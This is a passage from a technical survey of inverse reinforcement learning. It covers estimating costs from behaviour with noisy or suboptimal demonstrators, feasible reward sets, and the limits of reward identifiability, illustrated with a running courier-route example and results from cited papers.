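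Given these totals, Q is a weighted sum, and θ and RC can be estimated with an ordinary logit regression. But few engines reach 350,000 miles, so the replacement frequency there is poorly estimated, and the error spreads to lower mileages through the estimated value of the future. To address this, Aguirregabiria and Mira (2002) proposed replacing the raw frequencies with the fitted policy and estimating again, as many times as necessary. If the repetition converges, it reaches the same estimate as the nested algorithm applied to the choices alone. Rawat and Rust cite a 2026 method by Oğuz and Bray that avoids the inner loop and reportedly makes estimation up to a thousand times faster.

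### Two hundred million road segments

Zurcher's problem has about ninety mileage levels. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024) estimated route preferences on a road network with 200 million states, where each state is a road segment and each action is a turn.

They made the problem manageable partly by dividing the world into regions with separate reward models and merging segments that had only one way out. They also changed how the algorithm plans, because solving soft Bellman equations across a whole network takes much more computation than finding the single best path. Their algorithm, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning, uses the softmax policy for the first H steps away from the recorded route and the best path from there to the destination. With H unlimited, this is maximum-entropy IRL. With H = 1 it uses the choice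 model from Bayesian IRL, and with H = 0 it assumes no noise. The blog post *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) reports that a tuned H made the algorithm 70% faster than maximum-entropy IRL and more accurate.

The headline gain of 16 to 24% is a relative rise in the share of trips that exactly match the suggested route. For driving worldwide, that share rose from 42.8% with a hand-designed cost, made up of travel time and penalties, to 49.6%, a relative gain of 15.9%. The higher figure, 24.1%, is for scooters, motorcycles and other two-wheelers. The paper's abstract describes both gains as global, but according to its results table, global data for two-wheelers were unavailable. In the smaller set of cities that the table does cover, the two-wheeler share rose from 44.8% to 55.6%, also a gain of about 24%.

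In a rough comparison using the same table, the form of the reward model mattered more for predicting routes than the choice of noise model. For driving in the smaller set of cities, with the most flexible reward model, a method that assumes no noise matched 46.8% of trips, Bayesian IRL 49.9%, maximum-entropy IRL 50.1% and the new algorithm 50.3%. Allowing for noise raised the match rate by about three percentage points, while the choice among noise models changed it by less than half a point. Replacing the flexible reward with a simple weighted sum of features lowered the new algorithm's match rate by almost five points.

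A fitted reward can predict behaviour well without representing a preference. Barnes describes a road in Nottingham that Google's data marked as private because of a large gate. The gate is almost never closed, so drivers used the road regularly, and the algorithm learned a large positive reward for that segment. The reward compensated for the map's error and presumably did not reflect any liking for the gate. This was harmless for recommending the road but would mislead anyone who interpreted the reward as a preference. Barnes and colleagues also used trips by people who were using the app's navigation at the time, so some of the routes may reflect its advice as well as the travellers' wishes.

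### Movements with measurable noise

In these studies the noise stands for whatever the model leaves out, but researchers who study movement know more about its sources. The variability of a muscle command grows in proportion to the command's size, and the uncertainty of a sensation grows with the strength of the stimulus. Someone who reaches slowly for a cup may therefore be saving effort or avoiding the larger errors that come with larger commands. Obermayer and Muckler had no such model of the body's limitations and left out the operator's reaction delay.

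*Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics of the Human Sensorimotor System* (Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf, 2021) accounts for both motor and sensory noise in the estimation. In its model, the hand's next state is a linear function of its current state and the motor command, plus noise that grows with the command. The person receives only noisy sensations, combines them into a running estimate of where the hand is, and uses that estimate to choose commands that minimise a quadratic cost on average.

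The experimenter sees the hand but not the sensations, the person's estimate or the commands. To compute a likelihood, Schultheis and colleagues track a probability distribution over what the person believes. At each moment they

- use that distribution to predict where the hand will go next
- score the prediction against where it went
- revise the distribution in the light of the observed movement.

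Multiplying noise by an uncertain belief produces an awkward distribution, so the method replaces it with a normal distribution that has the same mean and variance. A search then finds the costs with the highest likelihood, solving the person's control problem again for each set of costs it tries.

Schultheis and colleagues tested this on simulated reaches with three unknown costs: the effort of each command, and the speed and acceleration of the hand at the end of the movement. With 100 simulated reaches per estimate, the typical error was 0.027 on a logarithmic scale. It rose to 1.766 when they ignored the noise that grows with the command, and to 0.702 when they replaced it with constant noise of the right average size. They took the size of the noise as known, which guaranteed that it was correct in these simulations, and estimated only the costs. They also fitted real reaches by a rhesus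 monkey. Simulations with the fitted costs looked much like the monkey's movements, but nobody knows the monkey's true costs, so the researchers could not check whether the estimates were right.

### Estimating the noise as well

Straub, Schultheis and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems*, estimated the noise together with the costs. Their method also handles nonlinear dynamics, such as those of a two-jointed arm, by approximating them as linear around the recorded movement. The four unknowns in each task were the cost of effort, the cost of final speed, the motor noise and the sensory noise. For every task they drew 100 sets of true values, simulated 50 trajectories from each, and compared their estimates with those of a maximum-entropy method that does not model the agent's senses.

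| Simulated task | Median relative error, Straub and colleagues | Median relative error, maximum-entropy baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 0.11 | 0.93 |
| Walking to a target | 0.31 | 1.99 |
| Pendulum | 0.12 | 2.21 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 0.41 | 3.82 |

An error of 0.11 means the estimate was typically within about 11% of the true value. An error of 0.41 is large enough to matter, and the baseline's errors are so large that its estimates are of little use.

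In another of their experiments, which resembles the courier's problem, an agent has to reach a target in a room lit on one side. The further it is from the light, the less precisely it can see its own position. It goes towards the light first and then to the target. It may have made the detour to find out where it was, or it may like being in the light. Straub and colleagues simulated 100 trajectories of an agent with no liking for the light. Their method recovered a preference close to zero and about the right amount of visual uncertainty. The baseline, which could not represent poor vision, wrongly attributed the detour to a preference for that side of the room. Leaving out one of the agent's limitations can thus distort the cost estimate, much as an error in the map distorted the Nottingham reward.

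All the main results of Straub and colleagues come from simulated agents that plan and perceive as the method assumes. These results show that the separation is possible in principle, but it is harder to establish whether the method works on people. The analyst also has to specify the form of the dynamics and the noise in advance, and Straub and colleagues expect ambiguous answers when there are many more unknowns.

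### Whether more data brings the estimate closer

An estimator is *consistent* if its error shrinks to zero as the amount of data grows. Maximum likelihood is consistent under standard conditions, provided that the behaviour model is correct and only one set of costs fits the behaviour. However, the movement studies maximise an approximate likelihood, which can leave an error that more data will not remove.

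Wang, Zhang and Ringh (2025), in *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems*, proved consistency for a method that does without a likelihood. They assume that the cost is a weighted sum of known features and that the analyst knows the dynamics, which may be curved and random. Let V(s) now stand for the lowest average cost from state s onwards. The shortfall of an action is then

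ψ(s, a) = cost(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s)

The shortfall of an action a is the extra cost of taking it now and acting optimally afterwards. It is zero for an optimal action and positive for any other. The method chooses weights and a function V to minimize the average shortfall of the recorded actions, while keeping the shortfall of every possible action at or above zero. It also requires the total shortfall over all states and actions to be at least 1, which rules out constant costs.

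To make this computable, Wang and colleagues approximate V and ψ by polynomials. The resulting problem is convex, so a solver cannot get stuck at a local minimum that isn't the global one. They prove that the true average shortfall of the demonstrated behaviour under the estimated cost goes to zero as the polynomial degrees, and then the number of recorded trajectories, grow. The weights converge to the true ones, up to scale, only if no other weights explain the behaviour (see "Which costs behaviour can and cannot reveal").

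Their simulations show why the polynomial degrees have to grow along with the amount of data. For an inverted pendulum, the error in the weights fell to about 5% after roughly 100 samples with low-degree polynomials, and to about 2% with higher degrees. More data after that made no visible difference. In another test, they estimated the pendulum's cost from slightly inaccurate dynamics and started the pendulum further from upright than in any demonstration. A controller that used the estimated cost performed better than one that copied the demonstrated actions.

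The theorem assumes that all the randomness is in the world and that the demonstrator always takes an optimal action, the same one each time it is in the same state. People rarely meet this condition. A courier who takes the slower route on 27 days in 100, for reasons the analyst cannot see, violates it. Some of the recorded actions then have a positive shortfall under the courier's true costs, and the weights that minimize the average shortfall need not be the true ones, no matter how long the record is.

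## Bounding how far behaviour falls short instead of modelling noise

A softmax model assumes that mistakes are rarer the more reward they lose, at a rate set by β. A weaker assumption is that each demonstrator, for whatever reason, loses at most ε compared with an optimal agent. The analyst then keeps every reward function under which this holds. These reward functions form the *ε-suboptimal feasible set*. Setting ε to zero is the same as assuming optimal behaviour.

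An earlier form of this idea comes from operations research. In *Data-driven Inverse Optimization with Imperfect Information*, Mohajerin Esfahani, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues (2015) scored a candidate objective by how much worse the observed decision is than the best decision under that objective. They also proposed a variant for agents whose decisions are known to fall short of the best by at most a fixed amount.

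### Two couriers and one stretch of cobbles

Ana takes the 40-minute route on 60% of days and otherwise takes the 38-minute route, whose cobbles have a hidden cost of c minutes. If c is below 2, her mistake is taking the 40-minute route, and she loses an average of 0.6 × (2 − c) minutes a day. If c is above 2, her mistake is taking the cobbled route, and she loses an average of 0.4 × (c − 2) minutes a day. If we know that her average loss is at most 0.6 minutes a day, then c is between 1 and 3.5.

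Ben dislikes the cobbles just as much, takes the 40-minute route on 20 days in 100, and loses at most 0.4 minutes a day. His record implies that c is between 0 and 2.5. Only values from 1 to 2.5 fit both people's records.

```
c in minutes     0     1     2     3     4
                 |-----|-----|-----|-----|
Ana                    [==============]
Ben              [==============]
Both                   [========]
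```

Both ranges contain 2, as anyone's would, because at c = 2 the routes are equally good, so no choice is a mistake and every upper limit on the loss is met. Ng and Russell found the same degeneracy with the zero reward. A lower limit on the loss would remove it. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) defines the set for an expert whose loss lies between two known limits. If Ana also loses at least 0.2 minutes a day, the middle of her range is ruled out, leaving 1 to 1.67 and 2.5 to 3.5. But an analyst will seldom know that someone loses at least a certain amount.

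### The set as linear constraints

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, extend this to sequences of choices and to any number of imperfect demonstrators. Let dₖ(s, a) be the discounted share of time that demonstrator k spends taking action a in state s. Its average reward per step is then Σ dₖ(s, a) r(s, a). A reward r belongs to the set if there is some function V for which

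V(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) for every state s and action a

(1 − γ) E[V(s₀)] − Σ dₖ(s, a) r(s, a) ≤ εₖ for every demonstrator k

where s₀ is the starting state. Any V that satisfies the first line is at least as high as the value an optimal agent could achieve, so the second line caps how far each demonstrator falls short of the optimum. The optimal value function itself satisfies the first line, so the constraints do not exclude any reward that belongs in the set. Both lines are linear in r and V, and a standard linear program can search the set.

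The rewards must also be non-negative and sum to 1. Without a rule that fixes their scale, ε would be meaningless, because halving every reward halves every loss.

### When another demonstrator helps

Each new demonstrator adds a constraint, so the set of possible rewards can shrink but never grow. It shrinks exactly when some reward in the set would make the new demonstrator lose more than its ε. If a third courier splits the days evenly and loses at most 1 minute, c must be between 0 and 4, which Ana's and Ben's behaviour already implied.

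Kim and colleagues also give a condition that is easier to check. Suppose earlier demonstrators have between them tried n pairs of state and action, and a newcomer spends a share α of its time on other pairs. The set shrinks if the newcomer's ε is below α/n. The proof uses a reward that assigns 1/n to every pair already tried and 0 to the rest. All the earlier demonstrators are optimal under this reward, but the newcomer falls short of optimal by α/n, which is more than ε, so the new constraint excludes the reward. With 50 pairs tried and a newcomer who spends a fifth of its time on others, the condition requires ε to be below 0.004. This is less strict than it looks because the rewards sum to 1 and are therefore small.

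Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, had studied an easier case, in which the analyst also observes one demonstrator known to be optimal. Their example is a racing team that can watch professionals, test drivers and newcomers. The optimal demonstrator shows which actions are best, and the others' behaviour limits how much worse the alternatives can be.

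In the original courier example, c has no upper limit because the optimal courier always takes the 40-minute route. Adding a colleague who always takes the cobbled route and loses at most 1.5 minutes by it limits c to 3.5. If the colleague takes that route on only one day in ten, the same bound on the average loss allows c to be as high as 17. In general, an action can be worse than the optimal one by at most the colleague's bound divided by how often the colleague takes that action. Poiani and colleagues prove that rarely taken actions also raise the number of demonstrations needed to estimate the set.

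### Two guarantees

If nobody in the record is optimal, it is less clear that the set narrows towards the right rewards. Kim and colleagues measure the error as the largest loss that the truly optimal policy would suffer under any reward left in the set. They assume throughout that the declared bounds are true.

One guarantee depends on how close a weighted mixture of the demonstrators comes to optimal behaviour. For any such mixture, the error is at most the sum of the differences between its time shares and those of the optimal policy, plus the mixture's average ε. If the differences add up to 0.1 and the average ε is 0.05, the optimal policy loses at most 0.15 under any remaining reward.

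The other guarantee does not require a near-optimal demonstrator. In an example with three routes, the canal road actually takes 30 minutes, the high street 35 and the bypass 40. A courier always takes the bypass, and the analyst correctly declares that the courier loses at most 10 minutes compared with the best route. A false cost function assigns 30 minutes to the canal road, 25 to the high street and 42 to the bypass. If that function were right, the courier would be losing 17 minutes, more than the declared limit, so the analyst can reject it even though the courier never takes the best route.

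The 17 minutes are the sum of three parts. The canal road is 5 minutes worse than the best route under the false costs, its lead over the bypass has grown by 2 minutes, and the courier's true loss is 10. Kim and colleagues prove the general result with the same sum. Suppose that for every reward that makes the optimal policy lose more than δ, there is a demonstrator for whom

- the loss is within δ of the declared ε under some reward that makes the optimal policy optimal, and
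- moving from that reward to the false one widens the optimal policy's lead over the demonstrator.

The three parts then add up to more than ε, the constraint excludes the false reward, and the error is at most δ.

Ruling out false cost functions this way requires a varied group of demonstrators and tight bounds. If the false function had put the bypass at 34 minutes, the courier would have lost only 9 minutes, which is within the 10-minute bound, and the function would have survived unless another courier's mistakes ruled it out. A cautious analyst who set the bound at 20 minutes instead of 10 could not have rejected even the original false function.

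An error of zero promises less than it seems to, because the set still contains the uninformative constant reward.

### Cases built to defeat the alternatives

Kim and colleagues constructed data on which two likelihood methods err by a fixed amount, while the feasible set is exactly or nearly correct.

To argue against maximum-entropy fitting, they give an example with two actions, the first of which is better. A good demonstrator takes the first action on all but a small fraction of occasions, so its ε is small. Several bad demonstrators always take the second action, so their ε is 1, the largest possible loss. A bound that loose rules out no reward function, so the bad demonstrators don't affect the feasible set. The maximum-entropy likelihood, however, still counts their choices as evidence. If the analyst fixes every β at 1, three bad demonstrators are enough for the fit to assign all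 the reward to the second action. Giving the bad demonstrators a smaller β raises the number needed but doesn't prevent the error.

The example is weaker evidence against softmax models than it first appears. A softmax agent with a positive β takes the better of two actions at least half the time, so demonstrators who always take the worse one contradict the model. The assumed model of error is therefore wrong here, and the feasible-set method succeeds because someone has specified which demonstrators to disregard.

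Ranking methods learn a reward from judgements that one demonstration is better than another. A counterexample to these methods has three actions and four demonstrators. One demonstrator always takes the first action, which is the best, two nearly always take the second, and one always takes the third. The method receives three correct judgements, each ranking one of the first three demonstrations above the fourth. Two of these judgements favour the second action, so the method assigns all the reward to it. One more judgement, ranking the best demonstration above either of the two middle ones, would put the first action ahead.

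### A grid with portals and a language model

The same paper compares the methods in a simulated 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals, which an agent can enter to move from one square to another. The optimal policy makes the right choice at every portal. Each demonstrator knows about certain portals and moves as if the others did not exist. In one test, each new demonstrator knows one more portal than the last, so the twentieth is optimal. In the other, each knows a single, different portal. The figures are the losses of the policy that is optimal under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

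| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 demonstrator | With 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly knowledgeable | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasingly knowledgeable | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The last two rows matter most because none of their demonstrators is close to optimal. Pooling twenty partial experts barely helped maximum entropy, which still rewards the detours that most of them take. However, Kim and colleagues fixed β at 1 instead of estimating it, and the mistakes came from not knowing the portals, a kind of error that softmax describes badly. A constant reward would also have achieved a perfect score of zero on this measure. Their method avoids constant rewards by choosing the feasible reward that best separates the demonstrators from a poor baseline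 policy.

For the language-model test, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, to score answers to arithmetic problems. Each answer is a chain of one to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five simulated demonstrators knew one tool and wrote a placeholder for the others. They then tested whether the trained model scored the correct answer above one with a single wrong tool. The feasible-set method succeeded 63.7% of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2% with all five, for an average of 70.2%. Maximum entropy averaged 32.3%, which is worse than guessing. But only the feasible-set method had a bad answer to compare against for each problem, with the placeholder in every call. Some of its advantage may come from that comparison rather than from the bounds.

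### Choosing one reward

A program that has to act needs a single reward, and choosing one from the set brings back assumptions that the set was meant to avoid. Besides the baseline rule, Kim and colleagues suggest penalising actions that no demonstrator took, or using known differences in performance between demonstrators. The penalty is risky if no demonstrator took the best action.

Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, start from a prior guess at the costs, ĉ, and do without an explicit ε. They choose the costs c that minimise

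α‖c − ĉ‖² + the expert's loss under c

where α sets how much the guess counts against the demonstrations. Suppose the guess for the cobbles is 1 minute and the record is Ana's. With α = 0.5 the estimate is 1.6 minutes. At any α of 0.3 or below it is exactly 2, where Ana's loss is zero. So the demonstrations pull the estimate towards indifference between the routes, which need not be where the truth is.

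Their inventory example shows how much the result depends on the guess. A shop pays 3 to order an item and 0.5 to store it, and sells it for 15. The simulated expert behaves as if storage cost 8 and ordering 5, and so keeps too little stock. From a guess of 4, 2 and 14 for ordering, storage and price, the method estimated 3.4, 2.3 and 14.1. The ordering estimate moved towards the true cost, but the storage estimate moved away from it, towards the expert's error. The learned policy was still close to optimal and differed only at the five highest stock levels. Junca and Leiva leave open how to choose α. Each α gives the same answer as some limit on the expert's loss, so the problem of choosing ε remains in another form.

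### Where ε comes from

Suppose that Ana's true c is 5. She then loses 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 minutes a day, and an analyst who sets ε to 0.6 minutes gets a range of 1 to 3.5, which excludes the true value. The analyst can't detect this error from the data, because the value of c that would make Ana indifferent always satisfies the bounds, so the set is never empty, however small ε is. If the analyst sets ε to 3 minutes instead, the range is −3 to 9.5, which is too wide to be very informative.

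When the bounds are unknown, Kim and colleagues advise starting with generous values and lowering them while checking performance on separate data. This works if there is an independent measure of performance. A racing team can time its drivers, but lap times give ε only if the drivers care only about speed. For most human preferences, measuring how far someone's behaviour falls short requires knowing the reward the analyst is trying to find.

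Lazzati and colleagues grade rewards instead of accepting or rejecting them at a cut-off. In their example, someone eats a muffin when cake is also available. The choice is suboptimal under a reward of 0.99 for the muffin and 1 for the cake, and also under a reward of 0 for the muffin and 1 for the cake, so a test of optimality rejects both. Lazzati and colleagues instead grade each reward by the loss from choosing the muffin, which is 0.01 for the first and 1 for the second, so the first counts as nearly right. Grading also needs less data. They prove that learning the exact set of rewards that pass the test can take at least as many observations of the expert as there are states, even when rewards and transitions have a simple linear form. Under the same conditions, the number of observations they need to estimate the grades does not depend on the number of states.

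### What the frequency of each mistake adds

A bound on total loss ignores most of the detail in the record. Suppose a courier takes the best of three routes on 75% of days, the canal road on 20% and the bypass on 5%. Under softmax with β = 0.5, the canal road is about 2.6 minutes worse than the best route and the bypass about 5.4 minutes worse, for an average loss of 0.8 minutes a day. An analyst who knows only that the loss is at most 0.8, and which route is best, can conclude that

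0.20 × (canal road's excess) + 0.05 × (bypass's excess) ≤ 0.8

The canal road could be up to 4 minutes worse and the bypass up to 16, so the analyst cannot tell which of them is worse. A longer record would not help, because the inequality does not change once the shares are known. Under softmax, by contrast, more days keep narrowing the estimate.

Softmax gets this precision by assuming that the courier takes the bypass less often because it is worse. If the only reason is that the courier rarely thinks of it, the softmax estimate of its cost is wrong, and a longer record makes the analyst more confident in that estimate, but the inequality still holds.

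## Which costs behaviour can and cannot reveal

Even if the softmax model is right, the courier is risk-neutral, and the observer has recorded enough trips to know the policy exactly, many cost functions explain the policy equally well. They can differ by an added constant, by scale, or by a transfer of cost between one step and the next (*potential shaping*). The observer cannot distinguish them by collecting more data of the same kind. Without these assumptions, there are also ambiguities between costs and the utility function ("Inferring a utility function from sequential choices") and between goals and errors ("Telling costs, risk aversion and mistakes apart").

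### Constants, scale and shaping

In a problem that never ends, adding the same amount k to every reward raises every value by k/(1 − γ). The differences between actions stay the same, so the policy does too. If the task ends, the policy can change. For example, adding 3 minutes to each leg of a trip makes a two-leg route less attractive relative to a one-leg route.

The scale of the reward is ambiguous because a softmax policy depends only on β × reward. Unless the observer knows β from another source, they can infer the ratios between costs from behaviour, but not their absolute size. Most of the theorems below assume that β is known, so they do not resolve this ambiguity.

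Shaping is easiest to see on the map with the ring road and the market square. If the cobbles count as two minutes, the courier's cost is 6 minutes for the lane out of the square and 5 for the paved street. An observer who assumes nothing about what makes up the costs could subtract 4 minutes from each road out of the square and add 4 minutes to the road into it.

| Road | From | To | True cost | Shaped cost |
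|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring road | Depot | Address | 10 | 10 |
| Road to the square | Depot | Square | 4 | 8 |
| Cobbled lane | Square | Address | 6 | 2 |
| Paved street | Square | Address | 5 | 1 |

In both columns a trip costs 10 minutes by the ring road, 10 by the lane and 9 by the street, so both predict the recorded shares of 30%, 30% and 40%.

In general, shaping gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Here Φ is −4 at the square and 0 at the depot and the address, with no discounting. The Φ added on reaching a state cancels the Φ subtracted on leaving it, so the total reward for a whole trip changes only by −Φ at the starting state. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in a state by the same Φ(s), which leaves the best action and the softmax probabilities unchanged. If Φ is the same everywhere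 and γ is below 1, shaping adds the same constant to every reward.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied shaping, in which programmers add bonuses to help a program learn faster. These bonuses can also change what the program learns. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a simulated bicycle that was rewarded for driving towards a goal but not penalised for driving away. It learned to ride in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. A bonus based on a potential avoids this because the bicycle loses as much by driving away as it gained by driving towards the goal. Ng and colleagues proved that such bonuses preserve the optimal policies, and that no other kind of added bonus does so under all transition probabilities. Because the optimal policies stay the same, an observer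 cannot tell from optimal behaviour whether such a bonus is present.

### Every reward that explains a softmax policy

Cao and colleagues worked out the complete set of explanations for a softmax policy π when β, γ and the transition probabilities are known. Choose any function v that assigns a number to each state. Then the reward

r(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

produces exactly the policy π, and every reward that produces π has this form.

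The true reward must have this form because log π(a | s) = β(Q(s, a) − V(s)) and Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]. Substituting the second equation into the first and solving for r gives the formula, with V in place of v.

To see that any v will do, pick one and compute r from the formula. Then r(s, a) + γE[v(s′)] equals v(s) + (1/β) log π(a | s). Putting this into the soft Bellman equation gives

(1/β) log Σ π(a | s) exp(β v(s)) = v(s)

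because the probabilities sum to 1. So v solves the equation, and since the solution is unique, v is the agent's value function under this reward. The difference between Q(s, a) and v(s) is then (1/β) log π(a | s), so the agent follows π.

Any two rewards in this set differ only by shaping. With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown rewards. The policy provides only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to 1. This leaves n numbers free, one value of v for each state. For Harold Zurcher's buses, with about 90 mileage levels and two actions, the policy provides about 90 numbers for about 180 unknown rewards.

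Setting v to zero gives r(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s). This reward fits any softmax policy perfectly, but it only restates how often the agent takes each action. Analysts avoid such answers by assuming more about the reward, as Rust did by reducing the costs of the buses to two unknowns. They also commonly fix the reward of one action in every state, for example at zero. Rawat and Rust call this assumption "far from innocuous". If it is wrong, the model still fits the behaviour perfectly, so analysts cannot tell from the fit that its predictions for a new environment may fail.

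### What choice frequencies add

The set would be much larger if the agent always chose perfectly. The courier who took the 40-minute route on 27% of days reveals that the other route is better by log(73/27)/β, or 2 minutes at β = 0.5. A courier who always takes the other route reveals only that it is better, whether by two seconds or two hours. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) calls information about the sizes of differences *cardinal* and information about the order of the options *ordinal*. Choices with softmax noise reveal cardinal information, while noiseless choices reveal only ordinal information.

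An optimal policy is therefore compatible with many rewards that are not shaped versions of each other. If one action is uniquely best in each state, a reward of 1 for that action explains the policy as long as every other action earns less than 1, whether 0.99 or −1,000. Skalse and colleagues give the exact condition. A reward explains the optimal policy if there is some function Ψ for which

r(s, a) + γE[Ψ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

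with equality for the optimal actions and strict inequality for all others. How far below Ψ(s) an inferior action falls can be anything. Under softmax, its probability fixes that distance.

An agent who makes mistakes reveals more than one who does not if its choices follow a softmax rule. A fixed error rate would not provide this extra information, and Skalse and colleagues point out that many other kinds of noise would not either. Even under softmax, the information is hard to collect when the differences in value between actions are large, because the observer has to measure the frequency of very rare mistakes.

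### A second courier, or a second workshop

The remaining ambiguity arises because a choice depends on both what the agent gets now and what it expects later. Observing agents who weigh the future differently can separate the two.

Each morning a courier's bicycle is either fresh or worn. If the courier has it serviced today, it will be fresh tomorrow; otherwise it will be worn. Riding a worn bicycle costs d more than riding a fresh one, and a service costs c. A service saves d tomorrow, which is worth γd today, so with β = 1 the log odds of the courier having the bicycle serviced are γd − c, whether it is fresh or worn today.

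A courier with γ = 0.5 has the bicycle serviced on 37.8% of mornings. The log odds are −0.5, so c = 0.5 + 0.5d, where c is the cost of a service and d is the cost of a worn bicycle. Apart from an added constant, the formula of Cao and colleagues allows only the rewards on this line. For example, the courier's choices fit a cost of 0 for a worn bicycle and 0.5 for a service, and they fit costs of 2 and 1.5 equally well.

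A second courier has the same costs but more patience, with γ = 0.9, and has a service on 47.5% of mornings. The log odds are −0.1, so c = 0.1 + 0.9d.

| Cost of a worn bicycle, d | Cost of a service implied by the first courier | Cost of a service implied by the second courier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.9 |

The two agree only if both costs are 1.

A different environment also works. Suppose the first courier moves to a town where a service leaves the bicycle fresh only half the time, and now has it serviced on 32.1% of mornings. The log odds of a service are −0.75, so c = 0.75 + 0.25d. This line crosses the courier's original line at the same point, where both costs are 1.

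Cao and colleagues prove the general result. The formula has a different unknown v in each environment, but the reward on the left is the same. Equating the formulas for two environments gives one linear equation for each state-action pair, or nk equations in 2n unknowns. If the environments differ enough, these equations determine the reward up to an added constant. This assumes that the two agents have the same rewards and that the observer knows β. Earlier work on agents who make no errors had recovered rewards from several environments only up to a constant and a scale.

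*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a computable test for "differ enough". The analyst puts the coefficients of the linear equations into a matrix and computes its rank, the number of independent equations. The reward is recoverable up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2n − 1. A second discount factor alone is enough only if the actions have sufficiently varied effects on the next state. In a simulated 10 × 10 grid, changing either the discount factor or the randomness of the agent's movements met this condition, and the recovered reward matched the true one up to a constant.

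Passing the test does not guarantee an accurate estimate. In the bicycle example, an error of 0.1 in the second courier's log odds shifts the estimate of d by 0.25. If the second courier's γ were 0.55 instead of 0.9, the two lines would be almost parallel, and the same error would shift the estimate by 2. Cao and colleagues note that stability against small errors is often a key requirement in practice. Rolland and colleagues show that the rank is also very sensitive to small errors in the estimated transition probabilities, and give a safety margin for such errors.

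### Costs that no choice can affect

Some costs stay hidden however many couriers the observer watches. If rain makes cobbles worse, the courier will avoid them on wet days, and the observer can measure the effect. But the courier may also dislike rain by the same amount on every route. The choice of route does not change whether it rains, so this dislike never affects behaviour. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward cannot be recovered from any number of experts whenever part of the state evolves independently of the agent's actions. Economic models often contain such variables, including the weather, customer demand and the stock market.

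A cost that behaviour cannot reveal may not matter. For example, a hidden dislike of rain has no effect on the courier's routes in any city, so a dispatcher planning routes can ignore it. It would matter if the courier could choose between jobs in a wet city and a dry one.

Rolland and colleagues therefore set a weaker goal than recovering the reward: every reward that fits the observed experts should produce the optimal policy in a new environment. They prove that this holds if and only if observing an expert in that environment would not rule out any more rewards. In one of their simulations, an agent moves on a grid while wind pushes it in the direction it blows. The reward was never recoverable, but after four experts with different wind patterns, further experts added no information, and the learned reward produced the optimal policy under a new pattern.

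Another simulation models a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies at random. Recovering the reward fully required a rank of 799, and data from two experts gave only 552. The learned reward still predicted the firm's behaviour when productivity was many times more volatile than in the training data. When the researchers also assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features (sales, existing capital and new investment), they recovered it exactly. A similar assumption can help on the courier's map. Assuming that costs are a weighted sum of minutes and kilometres of cobbles rules out the shaped costs in the first table, which don't have that form.

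### When the ambiguity does harm

Skalse and colleagues give a general test. An ambiguity is harmless for a given purpose if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result for that purpose. We can apply this test to a courier whose problem never ends.

| Purpose | Added constant | Scale | Shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the best policy in the same environment | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless |
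| Predict softmax choices in the same environment | Harmless | Harmless if β × reward is correct | Harmless |
| Predict softmax choices after the transitions change | Harmless | Harmless if β × reward is correct | Can mislead |
| Measure how much the courier minds one road | Misleads | Misleads | Misleads |

The true and shaped costs fit the courier's old behaviour equally well, but the shaped costs can mislead the observer when the map changes. Suppose the city builds an underpass, so that the road that used to end at the square now leads straight to the address. The observer assumes that this road costs the courier as much as before. With the true costs, this road beats the ring road by 10 − 4 = 6 minutes, and the softmax model predicts that the courier will take the ring road on 15% of trips. With the shaped costs, the advantage is only 10 − 8 = 2 minutes, and the prediction is 36%.

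The problem is worse if the reward can depend on the outcome of an action as well as on the action. Take the courier's original choice between a certain 40 minutes and a route that takes 30 minutes with probability 0.8 and 70 with probability 0.2. If the courier is risk-neutral, behaviour can reveal at most that the second route costs 38 on average. Costs of 30 for a clear run and 70 for a delay give that average, but so do 50 for a clear run and −10 for a delay. If the city removes the cause of the delays, the courier will prefer the second route under the first pair of costs and the certain 40 minutes under the second pair. Skalse and colleagues prove the general result that wherever the transition probabilities change, the average reward under a compatible reward function can take any value. This result depends on letting the reward vary freely with the outcome, so an observer who knows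 that the cost is travel time can rule out the second pair.

Some other kinds of data have the opposite weakness. Suppose the courier ranks completed trips without error, placing 30 minutes above 40 and 40 above 70. This ranking does not show whether the risky route is better than the certain one, because that depends on how much worse 70 minutes is than 40. Skalse and colleagues find that, when outcomes are random, such rankings are among the few common sources of data that may not determine the best policy even in the environment where they were collected. Combining two sources can help when each resolves something the other leaves open. But most sources leave similar gaps within a single environment, so observing the agent in another environment may help more than adding another kind of data.

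### How much data a reward needs

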